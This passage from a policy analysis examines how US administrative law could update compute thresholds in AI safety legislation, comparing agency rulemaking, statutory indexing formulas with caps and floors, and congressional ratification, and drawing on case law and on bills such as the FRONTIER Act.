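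A 1993 executive order by President Clinton requires White House review of rules that have an annual economic effect of at least $100 million or raise novel legal or policy issues. An update that covered 20 more developers and cost each of them $1 million a year would fall well short of $100 million, but the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) could easily call it novel. OIRA normally has up to 90 days for each review. Review can improve a rule, because OIRA checks the estimates of costs and benefits and collects the views of other departments, but it also gives the White House a chance to stall the rule. Congress can exempt a rule by statute, and OIRA can waive its own review.

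White House policy may also make it easier to raise a threshold than to lower it. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. Lowering a threshold would impose new costs, so it would probably count as a new regulation, while raising one would count as deregulation. The order exempts national security rules, and Commerce might try to use that exemption.

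Older statutes add to the agency's work. If an update would significantly affect many small companies, the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires the agency to analyze the burden and consider alternatives. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires White House approval before an agency asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. Getting that approval would delay an index based on a survey of developers, at least the first time.

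The Secretary can allow more than the minimum wait before the final rule takes effect, and probably should if some developers are in the middle of training runs that the new threshold would cover.

### How courts review the choice

The modern version of arbitrary-and-capricious review comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Manufacturers planned to install automatic belts that people could detach and leave detached. The Reagan administration decided that the requirement might therefore do little good, and repealed it. The Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags, the obvious solution if detachable belts were the problem.

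Under *State Farm*, a rule is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to agency expertise. A Secretary who lowered the threshold to punish a company for criticizing the President would be relying on an improper factor. A Secretary who adopted a sixfold annual gain when every study in the record found less than threefold would be contradicting the evidence. If small developers asked for an exemption and the Secretary never discussed it, the rule would ignore an important part of the problem, much as the seatbelt repeal did.

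Agencies face the same test when they relax a rule. A new administration that wanted to raise the threshold again would have to address the evidence for lowering it. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, thought an election was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess costs and benefits. That seems right. A new Secretary can give more weight to the burden on startups, but must still account for continued improvements in efficiency.

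Courts rarely catch a Secretary who has a political motive and a respectable technical explanation, because challengers seldom have evidence that the explanation is contrived. Challengers had such evidence in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), and the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Public comment makes political interference harder to hide, but it doesn't replace the independence that *Slaughter* took away.

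Courts defer heavily to agencies on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction to assume, when licensing power plants, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation. No permanent storage site existed, and the Court upheld the assumption partly because the commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and had overestimated other effects in the same analysis. Justice O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

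Measuring algorithmic progress is a similar problem. If published estimates range from twofold to sixfold a year, the Secretary could probably justify choosing threefold by acknowledging the range, explaining which studies were more convincing, and showing what the threshold would be under the other estimates. The choice would be harder to justify if the Secretary presented threefold as an established fact.

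*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) indicates that this deference survived *Loper Bright*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from a remote part of Utah. An appeals court found that the board's environmental review had not adequately covered the drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, wrote that judges interpret statutes for themselves but should defer substantially when an agency uses discretion granted by statute, and should not interfere with choices inside a "broad zone of reasonableness".

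The statute in *Seven County* requires agencies only to study environmental effects, not to act on them, so judges may defer less to a rule that imposes duties. The Court was much more demanding in *Ohio v. EPA*, decided a year earlier. Courts will probably give the Secretary a lot of latitude in judging how fast efficiency is improving, but less when the final rule leaves objections unanswered.

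### Skipping public comment

If a new training method suddenly cut the computation needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, the Secretary might not want to wait 17 months. The APA's good-cause exception would allow an immediate rule, but courts interpret it narrowly. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the appeals court in Washington struck down an emergency rule that let the manufacturer Navistar pay penalties and keep selling engines that didn't meet an emission standard. The judges saw no emergency beyond Navistar's own financial trouble, and they thought comment was "unnecessary" only for minor, routine changes.

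In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), by contrast, the Supreme Court accepted that the Health Secretary had good cause to skip public comment on a rule requiring many health care workers to get vaccinated against COVID-19. The Secretary had found that acting before the winter flu season would significantly reduce infections and deaths. A sudden training breakthrough could also justify skipping comment if the Commerce Secretary had evidence that developers were about to train dangerous models below the threshold. Ordinary yearly progress would not, because the agency can see it coming and courts are reluctant to excuse an emergency that an agency creates by waiting.

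Congress could plan for breakthroughs by letting the Secretary set a temporary threshold, lasting perhaps a year, while the ordinary procedure runs. That would be safer than relying on a judge to find good cause afterwards.

The APA also exempts rules to the extent that they involve a military or foreign affairs function. This exception arguably covered Treasury's thresholds for investment in Chinese AI companies, though Treasury took comments anyway. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Courts don't have to accept that definition, and some have required a rule to directly involve the conduct of international relations. Even Rubio's definition would be a poor fit for a rule requiring American developers to publish safety documents, because nothing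 has to cross a border.

The FRONTIER Act would require regulations to follow section 553 of the APA. Both exceptions are in section 553, so that wording wouldn't remove them.

### Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House, sorts companies into tiers. A "frontier developer" is any company that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years is "large" and must also publish a safety framework and pay for annual audits. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer becomes "very large" and must also hire a licensed outside evaluator.

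Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary "increase" the compute threshold and the dollar amounts. The Under Secretary must set each at the level he or she "determines is best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, after considering algorithmic and hardware efficiency, development costs, inflation and the effect on certain covered companies. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase can take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

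The phrase "determines is best calculated" grants discretion about as clearly as a statute can. But section 3(f) aims to hold risk constant, rather than capability as clause B does, so an efficiency index wouldn't be enough. The Under Secretary would also need evidence about which models are dangerous, and that evidence changes as defenses improve.

The problem is that the Under Secretary can only raise the threshold. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations is just capable enough to present catastrophic risk, and two years later developers can build an equally dangerous one with a ninth of the computation. The criteria would then support a threshold of 1.1 × 10^25. The Under Secretary could cite this algorithmic progress as a reason not to raise the threshold, but would have to leave it at 10^26.

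As chips get cheaper, more harmless models cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms make each new model at 10^26 more capable than the last, so the case for raising the threshold gets weaker unless defenses keep up.

It is unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse an increase. If one regulation raised the threshold to 10^27 and a later Under Secretary wanted to lower it back to 10^26, a developer could object that the statute authorizes only increases. The government would reply that agencies can normally repeal their own regulations and that Congress chose 10^26. The government has the better argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the statute.

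Some of the drafting looks unfinished. Section 3(f) refers to "subsection (l)" for the compute threshold, but the definitions are numbered. The threshold is the twelfth definition and "l" is the twelfth letter, so a court would probably work out what Congress meant. A bigger problem is that the Under Secretary must consider the effect on companies subject to sections 5 and 6, which contain the evaluator requirement and the rule that higher tiers carry the duties of lower ones. A startup that exceeds 10^26 operations but belongs to neither higher tier has its main duties under section 4, so the text doesn't clearly require the Under Secretary to consider the burden on that startup.

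The 180-day wait is also odd. A waiting period normally gives companies time to prepare for new duties, and the APA's 30-day wait does not apply to rules that relieve a restriction, as raising the threshold would. The longer wait would make more sense if the Under Secretary could also lower the threshold.

### Why drafters might want an upward-only power

The sponsors wanted a narrow law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin praising the bill for concentrating on a "handful of companies", and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the agency's rulemaking power "narrow". Because the agency can only raise the threshold, a member of Congress can vote for 10^26 knowing that no official can later extend the law to smaller training runs. A major questions challenge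 is also unlikely, since the agency can only shrink the law's coverage.

An upward-only power suits the dollar amounts. Inflation makes $50 million worth less each year, so a fixed amount gradually covers smaller companies and needs raising. The drafters may have treated the compute threshold the same way because they expected 10^26 operations to become ordinary too.

The definition of catastrophic risk gives that theory some support. Help with building a weapon counts only if the help "is not publicly available". Once anyone can download a model that gives such help, another equally capable model might add no risk under the definition. But a separate exclusion for public information doesn't apply if the information is available only from other AI models, so the argument may not succeed.

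An agency that can only raise its threshold would also seldom have to defend it in court, because the plaintiffs who can most easily sue are developers that a lower threshold newly covers.

A power only to raise the threshold is easier to defend if states can regulate the models that the federal law leaves out. But the July version would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold, the models that dropped out could escape both federal and state rules.

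### The later bills

By December 2026, Congress had several stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Schiff introduced his bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. All three proposals would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally backed the revised FRONTIER Act.

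The comparison doesn't cover how each bill would update a threshold, so it's unclear whether the July bill's upward-only clause survived. When Representative Sara Jacobs announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, she said it was "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That could mean a power to move the threshold up or down, a capability test, or just a general rulemaking power. Those options would fare very differently in court after *Loper Bright*.

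A company would have a much stronger reason to sue over a lowered threshold if the change subjected it to duties like those in these bills than if it only had to publish a report. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. But a Congress willing to let an agency restrict AI development would have little reason to object to letting it revise a threshold.

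Anthropic's draft AI bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would limit agency rulemaking. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticizes it as "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for outside evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also override many state laws, only Congress could impose stronger rules. Anthropic has since said it will revise the wording on state laws.

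The draft also requires Commerce to ask a federal court for permission to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department. This standard applies to blocking orders, not thresholds, but the same words in an update clause would remove the deference agencies receive under *Baltimore Gas* and *Seven County*, and a judge would have to pick the best estimate of algorithmic progress.

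### Startups and the 10^25 line

24/7 Wall St. reproduced a post by the investor David Sacks about the 10^25 threshold in the Anthropic draft. Sacks accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Sacks has a point about the trend. A run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024, so a run of 10^25 cost over $10 million. If the price of computation falls by a factor of 1.3 each year, the smaller run will cost around $3 million after five years, which many startups could afford. If an agency also lowers the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, startups will cross it sooner.

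One answer is that a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large company's. If a startup can match a 2026 frontier model for $3 million, the law's original reason for covering the frontier model also applies to the startup's, unless defenses have improved. Sacks's argument works better against heavy duties than light ones, because a startup can manage to publish a short report but may not be able to hire a permanent outside evaluator.

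Congress could also exempt companies based on low revenue alone, as an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act did, but then a lab with plenty of investors' money and no sales could train frontier models without any duties under the Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls this the "Ilya loophole". The July version closed it by dropping the revenue requirement from the lowest tier and counting AI spending in the higher ones. An agency that could adjust both the spending test and the compute threshold could protect most startups without exempting a well-funded lab.

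### What California tried

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given an agency more freedom to change the number of operations. From January 1, 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have replaced the final text's 10^26 with a higher or lower number. If the agency missed that date, the original number would have stayed in force until it acted. This default is sensible because a delay would leave the law with an outdated threshold rather than none. The agency could also have reset a separate threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models, which started at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million.

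California's agency had limited power to bring more models under the law by lowering the main threshold, because it couldn't change the $100 million cost floor. If a run of 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, a run of 3.3 × 10^25 would have cost about $33 million and stayed exempt however low the agency set the threshold. As computation got cheaper, even some runs above 10^26 would have become exempt. The agency could also raise the threshold, so in practice it could have removed models from the law much more easily than it could have added them.

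California legislators were more cautious the next year. Their successor bill, SB 53, at first let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation so that the law would keep up with the technology (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns before the bill became law.

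## The case for putting the formula in the statute

Legislators who don't want an official to choose the compute threshold can set it themselves, years in advance, by writing a formula into the statute. Congress already does this with dollar amounts, and agencies recalculate some of them every January and publish the results in a short notice. But no efficiency index is as dependable as the price and output statistics behind those formulas.

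### What the formula leaves to the agency

If Congress fixes the starting number, the index, the arithmetic, the publication date and the limits on each change, the Secretary of Commerce has almost nothing to interpret, so courts have little to review under *Loper Bright*. The Secretary only applies the arithmetic to the data, so there is no policy choice to defend under *State Farm*. The scheme also resembles the tariff that the Supreme Court upheld in 1928, and *Bowsher* does not bar it if the President can dismiss the official who does the calculation.

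A formula in the statute is also a binding commitment of the kind Kydland and Prescott recommended. A developer who wants another year's grace would have to persuade Congress to amend the statute, not just lobby the Secretary.

It is much faster as well, because it makes most of the steps in the illustrative 17-month rulemaking unnecessary.

### Merger filings and gross national product

Companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait before completing it. In 2000 Congress tied the size of deal that triggers this duty to gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country's residents produce:

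threshold = $50 million × (GNP for the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP for the year ending September 30, 2003)

The U.S. Code puts the adjustment rule for merger-notification thresholds in a parenthesis after the dollar figure and uses the method from an older provision on company directors. That provision raises or lowers the amounts with GNP, "as determined by the Department of Commerce or its successor", and requires the FTC to publish them by January 31.

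The threshold rose 5.93 percent for 2026, from $126.4 million to $133.9 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) is two pages long, mostly tables, and contains no cost estimates or replies to comments. The FTC published it on January 16, and the new figures took effect on February 17.

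Indexing to GNP was a policy choice, because the economy usually grows faster than prices. When Congress revised the filing fees in a later law, it tied the deal sizes to GNP but the fees to consumer prices. Holding performance constant in a compute formula is also a policy choice.

Congress gave the FTC no discretion over the arithmetic, but the same statute lets it define terms and exempt harmless kinds of deals if it uses notice-and-comment rulemaking and the Justice Department agrees. This division would suit compute thresholds well.

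### Civil penalties and consumer prices

Congress used a similar formula in 2015 to stop inflation from eroding fines. Each January, agencies multiply their maximum civil penalties by

October consumer price index ÷ previous October's consumer price index

and round to the nearest dollar. The multiplier for 2025 was 1.02598, so a $10,000 maximum became $10,260.

The act, reproduced in the U.S. Code, orders agencies to make these adjustments "notwithstanding section 553", the part of the APA that requires public comment. The Justice Department therefore issued its adjustment in the Federal Register (2025) without taking comments or delaying the effective date. The Department of Labor (2016) had already explained that comment would be pointless because the formula left "little room for discretion".

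A formula in the statute also eliminates most White House review. Vought (2026) told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that routine adjustments with an annual impact below $100 million generally don't need this review. He also noted that some agencies had replaced the dollar amounts in their regulations with the formula, so they no longer have to amend the regulations every year.

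Chen (2016), in *Inflation-Based Adjustments in Federal Civil Monetary Penalties*, traces much of the trouble with an earlier version of the penalty formula to a 10 percent cap that Congress imposed in 1996 on each penalty's first adjustment. A penalty that needed to double to recover its old value could rise by only a tenth, and because later adjustments counted only the inflation since the previous one, it never caught up. The cap and crude rounding rules together could then freeze some penalties until prices had risen by at least 45 percent.

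Some agencies tried to work around these faults, but Chen concludes that the workarounds violated the act's plain text and that only Congress could fix it. Congress's own auditors reported the problems in 2003, and Congress fixed them twelve years later with a one-time catch-up increase of up to 150 percent. If a compute formula contained a comparable mistake, the threshold could be wrong by several orders of magnitude before Congress corrected it.

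### The missing October

The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not produce a consumer price index for October. The penalty formula requires the October figure and provides no substitute.

In January 2026 the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, improvised an adjustment by comparing November with the previous November, and raised its penalties accordingly. In April, Vought, who directs the White House budget office, cancelled the 2026 adjustment for the whole government. He reasoned in a memo that the act gave agencies no authority to calculate the adjustment another way, and that trying would invite lawsuits. In May the board restored its 2025 amounts, explaining in *Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) that it had "no discretion" to set others. The Department of Labor (2026) also left its penalties unchanged.

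The damage may last longer than a year. The adjustment due in January 2027 should compare October 2026 with October 2025, the same missing month, so on the memo's reasoning agencies would have to skip that one too. If they start again in 2028, they will count only the inflation since October 2026, and the penalties will permanently lose two years of inflation unless Congress acts. The merger formula avoids this problem because it always goes back to the 2003 base year, so the next available figure would make up for a missed one.

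The Treasury Department needed the same October figure to calculate payments on inflation-protected bonds, and it had a rule ready. The Code of Federal Regulations' *31 CFR Part 356* (2020) directs Treasury to extend the latest index by one month at the average pace of the previous year:

missing month = last month × (last month ÷ same month a year earlier)^(1/12)

Treasury announced the resulting figure, 325.604, in *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* and said it would not replace that figure even if the real one was later published.

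The substitute figure for October was probably too high. The U.S. Treasury's *Ref CPI and Index Ratios for January 2026* (2025) lists 324.800 for September and 324.122 for November, both below the substitute. The Cleveland Fed, which needed October figures for its own inflation measures, spread the change between September and November evenly over the two months. Applied to the overall index, that method gives about 324.5. But bondholders knew in advance what would happen, and the two results differ by only about 0.35 percent.

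A compute formula is at least as likely to lose its index. The research institute could run out of money, or developers could stop disclosing how much computation they use. Losing the index would be a bigger problem for Clause C, the simplified statutory formula, than for the penalty act, because Clause C defines a frontier model by a number that depends on "the index for the current year". If that index doesn't exist, a developer could argue that there is no threshold and therefore no duty.

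### An index that isn't settled

The main objection to a formula is that the efficiency index is much less settled than a price index. Defenders can correctly reply that price indexes are conventions too, since statisticians choose which goods to count, and that a formula needs a repeatable number more than a perfect one. But alternative ways of filling the October gap differ by a fraction of a percent, while alternative ways of measuring algorithmic efficiency differ by multiples.

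*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates the annual gain at around tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The author acknowledges that this might change from day to day for arbitrary reasons. The published estimates collected in the article range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars.

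Before anyone could calculate the index, Congress or the agency would have to make several choices about what to measure.

One is which benchmark to use. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and models improve at different speeds on different ones. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics in September 2026 but not on software engineering. Developers can also train specifically for a benchmark, which would make efficiency appear to improve faster than it has. And when new models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer distinguish them, so the index needs a new benchmark.

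The choice of reference models and performance levels matters just as much. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, measures how fast the computation required for each of several capability levels fell. The median rate is 16 times a year, while an average using the author's own weights is about 60 times. After four years, these rates would produce thresholds about 200 times apart, even though they come from the same data.

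The comparison also depends on scale. In the experiments behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI. A government laboratory could get a repeatable number by training small models to the same score each year with the best published methods, but that number might not apply to runs billions of times larger.

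Some models learn from the output of a larger "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training computation. An index that counts only the smaller model's training would show efficiency jumping about thirtyfold, but most of that gain disappears if the index also counts the teacher's training. Neither method is obviously wrong, because a developer who already has a strong model can make a copy with little computation, while a newcomer without access to one can't.

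Post-training is the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Epoch AI says existing estimates don't fully capture its improvements, partly because developers publish so little about how much computation it takes. A statute that counts post-training toward the threshold should also count it in the index, because otherwise the formula would adjust one quantity by the growth of a different one.

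Inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer a question, raises a similar problem. A model that thinks for longer can match one that took more computation to train. Unless the index limits thinking time, these gains will look like more efficient training. An index of running costs would be a poor substitute, because competition and cheaper hardware also lower prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten a year for frontier models, but by a factor of about three after adjusting for both.

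### What four years do to the threshold

Over four years, the update formula lowers a threshold of 10^26 operations to about 6.3 × 10^24 if efficiency doubles annually, and to about 1.2 × 10^24 if it triples. The resulting thresholds differ by a factor of five, even though most researchers would consider the two efficiency estimates close.

The gap is much bigger across Epoch AI's interval. The second column below applies the formula without limits. The others limit how far the threshold can fall each year, to no less than a third or no less than half of the previous year's number.

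| Annual efficiency gain | No cap | Falls to a third at most | Falls to half at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 3× | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 50× | 1.6 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Without a cap, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost 400,000. No legislature would knowingly vote for a formula whose results could vary that much. A threshold of 1.6 × 10^19 would cover student projects.

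### Caps, floors and fallbacks

A cap solves this problem bluntly. In the last column, every estimate reaches the cap every year, so the index makes no difference. A statute that halved the threshold each January would have the same effect, and it would be simple and hard to challenge. But if efficiency improves tenfold a year, after four years a model will need only 10^22 operations to match the original performance, and the capped threshold will be over 600 times too high.

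Capping each cut at one-third of the threshold's previous level lets the index have some effect while limiting the harm from a bad estimate. Congress should combine the cap with a fixed base year, as in the merger formula. If efficiency rises tenfold in one year and then stops improving, the threshold falls to a third of its original level, then a ninth, then a tenth, where it should be. Under the 1996 penalty design, it would have stayed at a third.

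A floor protects small developers and universities. With a floor of 10^24 operations and efficiency tripling every year, the threshold would reach the floor in the fifth year. From then on, developers could build models as capable as the original frontier models without any duties under the law. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of efficiency gains from threefold to sixtyfold a year, expects compute-based rules to become infeasible eventually anyway, for instance if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. It is therefore reasonable for the formula to stop at the floor and for Congress to reconsider at that point whether computation is still a useful measure.

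The fallback should be automatic. Treasury's bond rules are a good model because they also cover an index that is revised, rebased or discontinued. Treasury keeps using the original figure after a revision. If the index disappears or changes fundamentally, Treasury picks an appropriate alternative after consulting the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Copying Treasury's extrapolation rule would be riskier, because it fills in only one month of inflation and a missing efficiency index could mean guessing a whole year's progress. A fixed assumption near the low end of the estimates, such as a doubling, would keep the threshold moving without a large error in the direction that burdens developers.

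Agencies need to take public comment when they change the method for calculating a threshold. When the Commerce Department revised how it calculated national output, the Federal Trade Commission was late publishing that year's thresholds for companies that share directors. Revisions to GNP are usually small, but switching an efficiency index from the median to a weighted average could change the threshold by a factor of three or four in a single year. Companies should be able to contest a choice like that, but taking comments on routine arithmetic would waste time.

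### A sample clause

A version of clause C with these safeguards might read:

> (a) The threshold is 10^26 operations, multiplied by the efficiency index for 2026 and divided by the index for the latest year, rounded to two significant figures.
>
> (b) The Secretary shall publish the index and the threshold by January 31 each year, notwithstanding section 553 of title 5. The new threshold takes effect 90 days later. Until then, the previous threshold applies.
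>
> (c) No annual change may reduce the threshold below one-third of the previous threshold or raise it above three times the previous threshold. The threshold may not fall below 10^24 operations.
>
> (d) If the Secretary cannot calculate the index for a year, the Secretary shall assume that efficiency doubled in that year.
>
> (e) The Secretary shall calculate the index by the method in section 4. The Secretary may change that method only by a rule under section 553, only to measure more accurately the training computation needed to match the performance specified in section 4, and only if the new method also applies to 2026.

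The last condition in (e) is easy to overlook. Without it, the Secretary could switch to a new benchmark but keep the old figure for 2026, and the formula would then divide numbers that measure different things.

An outside institute could do the measuring under (b), as a private company does for the universal service charge, as long as the Secretary must approve the result. The 90-day delay is longer than the FTC's because a developer may need time to write a safety framework. Without the sentence keeping the previous threshold in force, someone could argue that a missing index means there is no threshold.

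Subsection (e) brings back some of the problems the formula was supposed to remove. Changing the method would take as long as any other rulemaking, and courts would review the Secretary's reasons. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks become too easy too quickly to track long-run trends, so if section 4 names a single test, the Secretary may need a new rule every year or two. A large collection of tests, including some that no current model can pass, should last longer.

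## The case for requiring Congress to approve each update

Congress could also keep the final decision for itself. Under this design, called legislative ratification, an agency would study the evidence and propose a new compute threshold, which would take effect only if Congress enacted it. This gives a threshold the firmest legal footing available, but Congress may never vote on the proposal.

### Senator Schmitt's argument

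Twenty Republican senators formed a working group after *Loper Bright* to decide how Congress should respond. Their chairman, Eric Schmitt of Missouri, published his own conclusions in *The Post-Chevron Working Group Report* (2025). Schmitt thinks members of Congress delegate so freely because it spares them "hard votes". Agencies then impose the unpopular policies, and voters can't remove the officials responsible. He rejects the idea that only unelected experts can write the rules of a modern state.

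This argument applies well to compute thresholds because choosing one is a policy judgment. In Schmitt's view, that judgment should be made by someone voters can remove at the next election.

In his drafting guide, Schmitt tells congressional staff to define every key term, to assign "numeric values, dates, and trade-offs" themselves, and to avoid phrases like "appropriate", "reasonable" and "as defined by the Secretary". His examples of bad drafting include the nuclear safety law that the Supreme Court cited in *Loper Bright* as an express delegation. Clause A would fail his test because it leaves a term undefined, so an agency can give it its own meaning, and clause B would fail because the Secretary of Commerce can replace the number. Schmitt also advises drafters to assume that courts will uphold every delegation, so Congress has to limit itself.

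To show that Congress can write technical law, he quotes a passage of the Clean Air Act that allows no more than 8 percent of coke oven doors and 1 percent of lids to leak. But those figures are minimum requirements for regulations that the Environmental Protection Agency writes, so Congress still relied on an agency. Coke ovens also change much more slowly than AI.

*Slaughter*, decided a year after the report, strengthens Schmitt's case because it gives the President more control over any official who sets a threshold. If Congress sets the threshold by statute, the President can veto a change to it but can't change it alone.

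### What a developer could still challenge

If Congress enacts a threshold of 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a developer can't argue that an agency exceeded its authority, because no agency made the decision. The APA's requirements for public comment and reasoned explanation don't apply to Congress. The nondelegation and major questions doctrines don't apply either, and the threshold would pass even Justice Gorsuch's stricter nondelegation test.

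A court could still ask whether the threshold is rational, but that test is very easy to pass. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that economic legislation may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Unlike an agency, Congress wouldn't have to explain its choice of estimate, so a badly chosen number would be as hard to challenge in court as a good one. A developer might also argue that a duty to publish safety documents violates its freedom of speech, but it could make that argument about any threshold.

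This protection depends on how Congress words its approval. The REINS Act, a bill Senator Rand Paul introduced, would prevent major agency rules from taking effect until Congress approves them. Schmitt says approval would strengthen a rule's constitutional basis. But under the version the House passed in 2023, approval gives the agency no new authority and leaves every legal claim against the rule intact. A developer could therefore sue over an approved threshold almost as if Congress had never voted.

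Without a provision like that, courts would probably treat approval as curing any defect. In *Swayne & Hoyt v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court said that Congress may ratify an official act it could have authorized, even if the official lacked the power at the time. The safest wording would avoid the question by amending the statute directly:

> "In section 3 of the Act, strike '10^26' and insert '3.3 × 10^25'."

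### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed this design for AI in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing program at the Department of Energy. On request, the developer would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves). A developer could not release the system without complying, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for violations.

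The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an "advanced artificial intelligence system" by rule. The definition would take effect only after the Secretary sent the rule to Congress and a joint resolution approving it became law. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the President, like an ordinary bill.

This power has some advantages over the others proposed in Congress. The Secretary could propose raising or lowering the threshold, unlike the official in the FRONTIER Act, and could also propose replacing the whole definition, for example with a capability test if computation stopped being a useful measure. Requiring Congress's approval also seems more appropriate here than for a light reporting duty, because a company that crosses the threshold may have to give the government its most valuable property.

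But the bill would not require anyone to update the threshold. The Secretary "may" propose a definition, and Congress may ignore it. The bill sets no deadline for a vote and does not exempt an approval resolution from the filibuster, so the resolution would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a yearly plan for federal oversight that accounts for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Congress could therefore learn every year that its threshold was out of date and never vote on a new one.

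The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least give members an occasion to reconsider the threshold. If efficiency tripled every year until then, a threshold still at 10^26 would be more than 2,000 times too high.

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a member of Schmitt's working group, became a cosponsor. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said this might help the bill get a hearing in the Commerce Committee, where Blackburn chairs a subcommittee, but that the AI industry's opposition could still stop it.

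### The "alternate definition" of 2024

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced an earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have let a new Commerce Department office block the release of models that posed unacceptable chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Its main definition also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but applied "except as provided in subparagraph (B)", which is headed "Alternate definition".

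Subparagraph (B) directs the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress "recommended changes, if any" at least every two years, based on what models can do to create those risks, but it doesn't contain an alternate definition. No other provision gives the recommendations legal effect. Because a recommendation is only advice, a court would almost certainly find that they don't take effect automatically, though the word "except" might suggest otherwise. To change the threshold, Congress would have had to pass an ordinary amendment.

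The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later. The Risk Evaluation Act improves on it slightly, because members would receive a finished rule they could approve in a single sentence.

### Why one chamber can't decide alone

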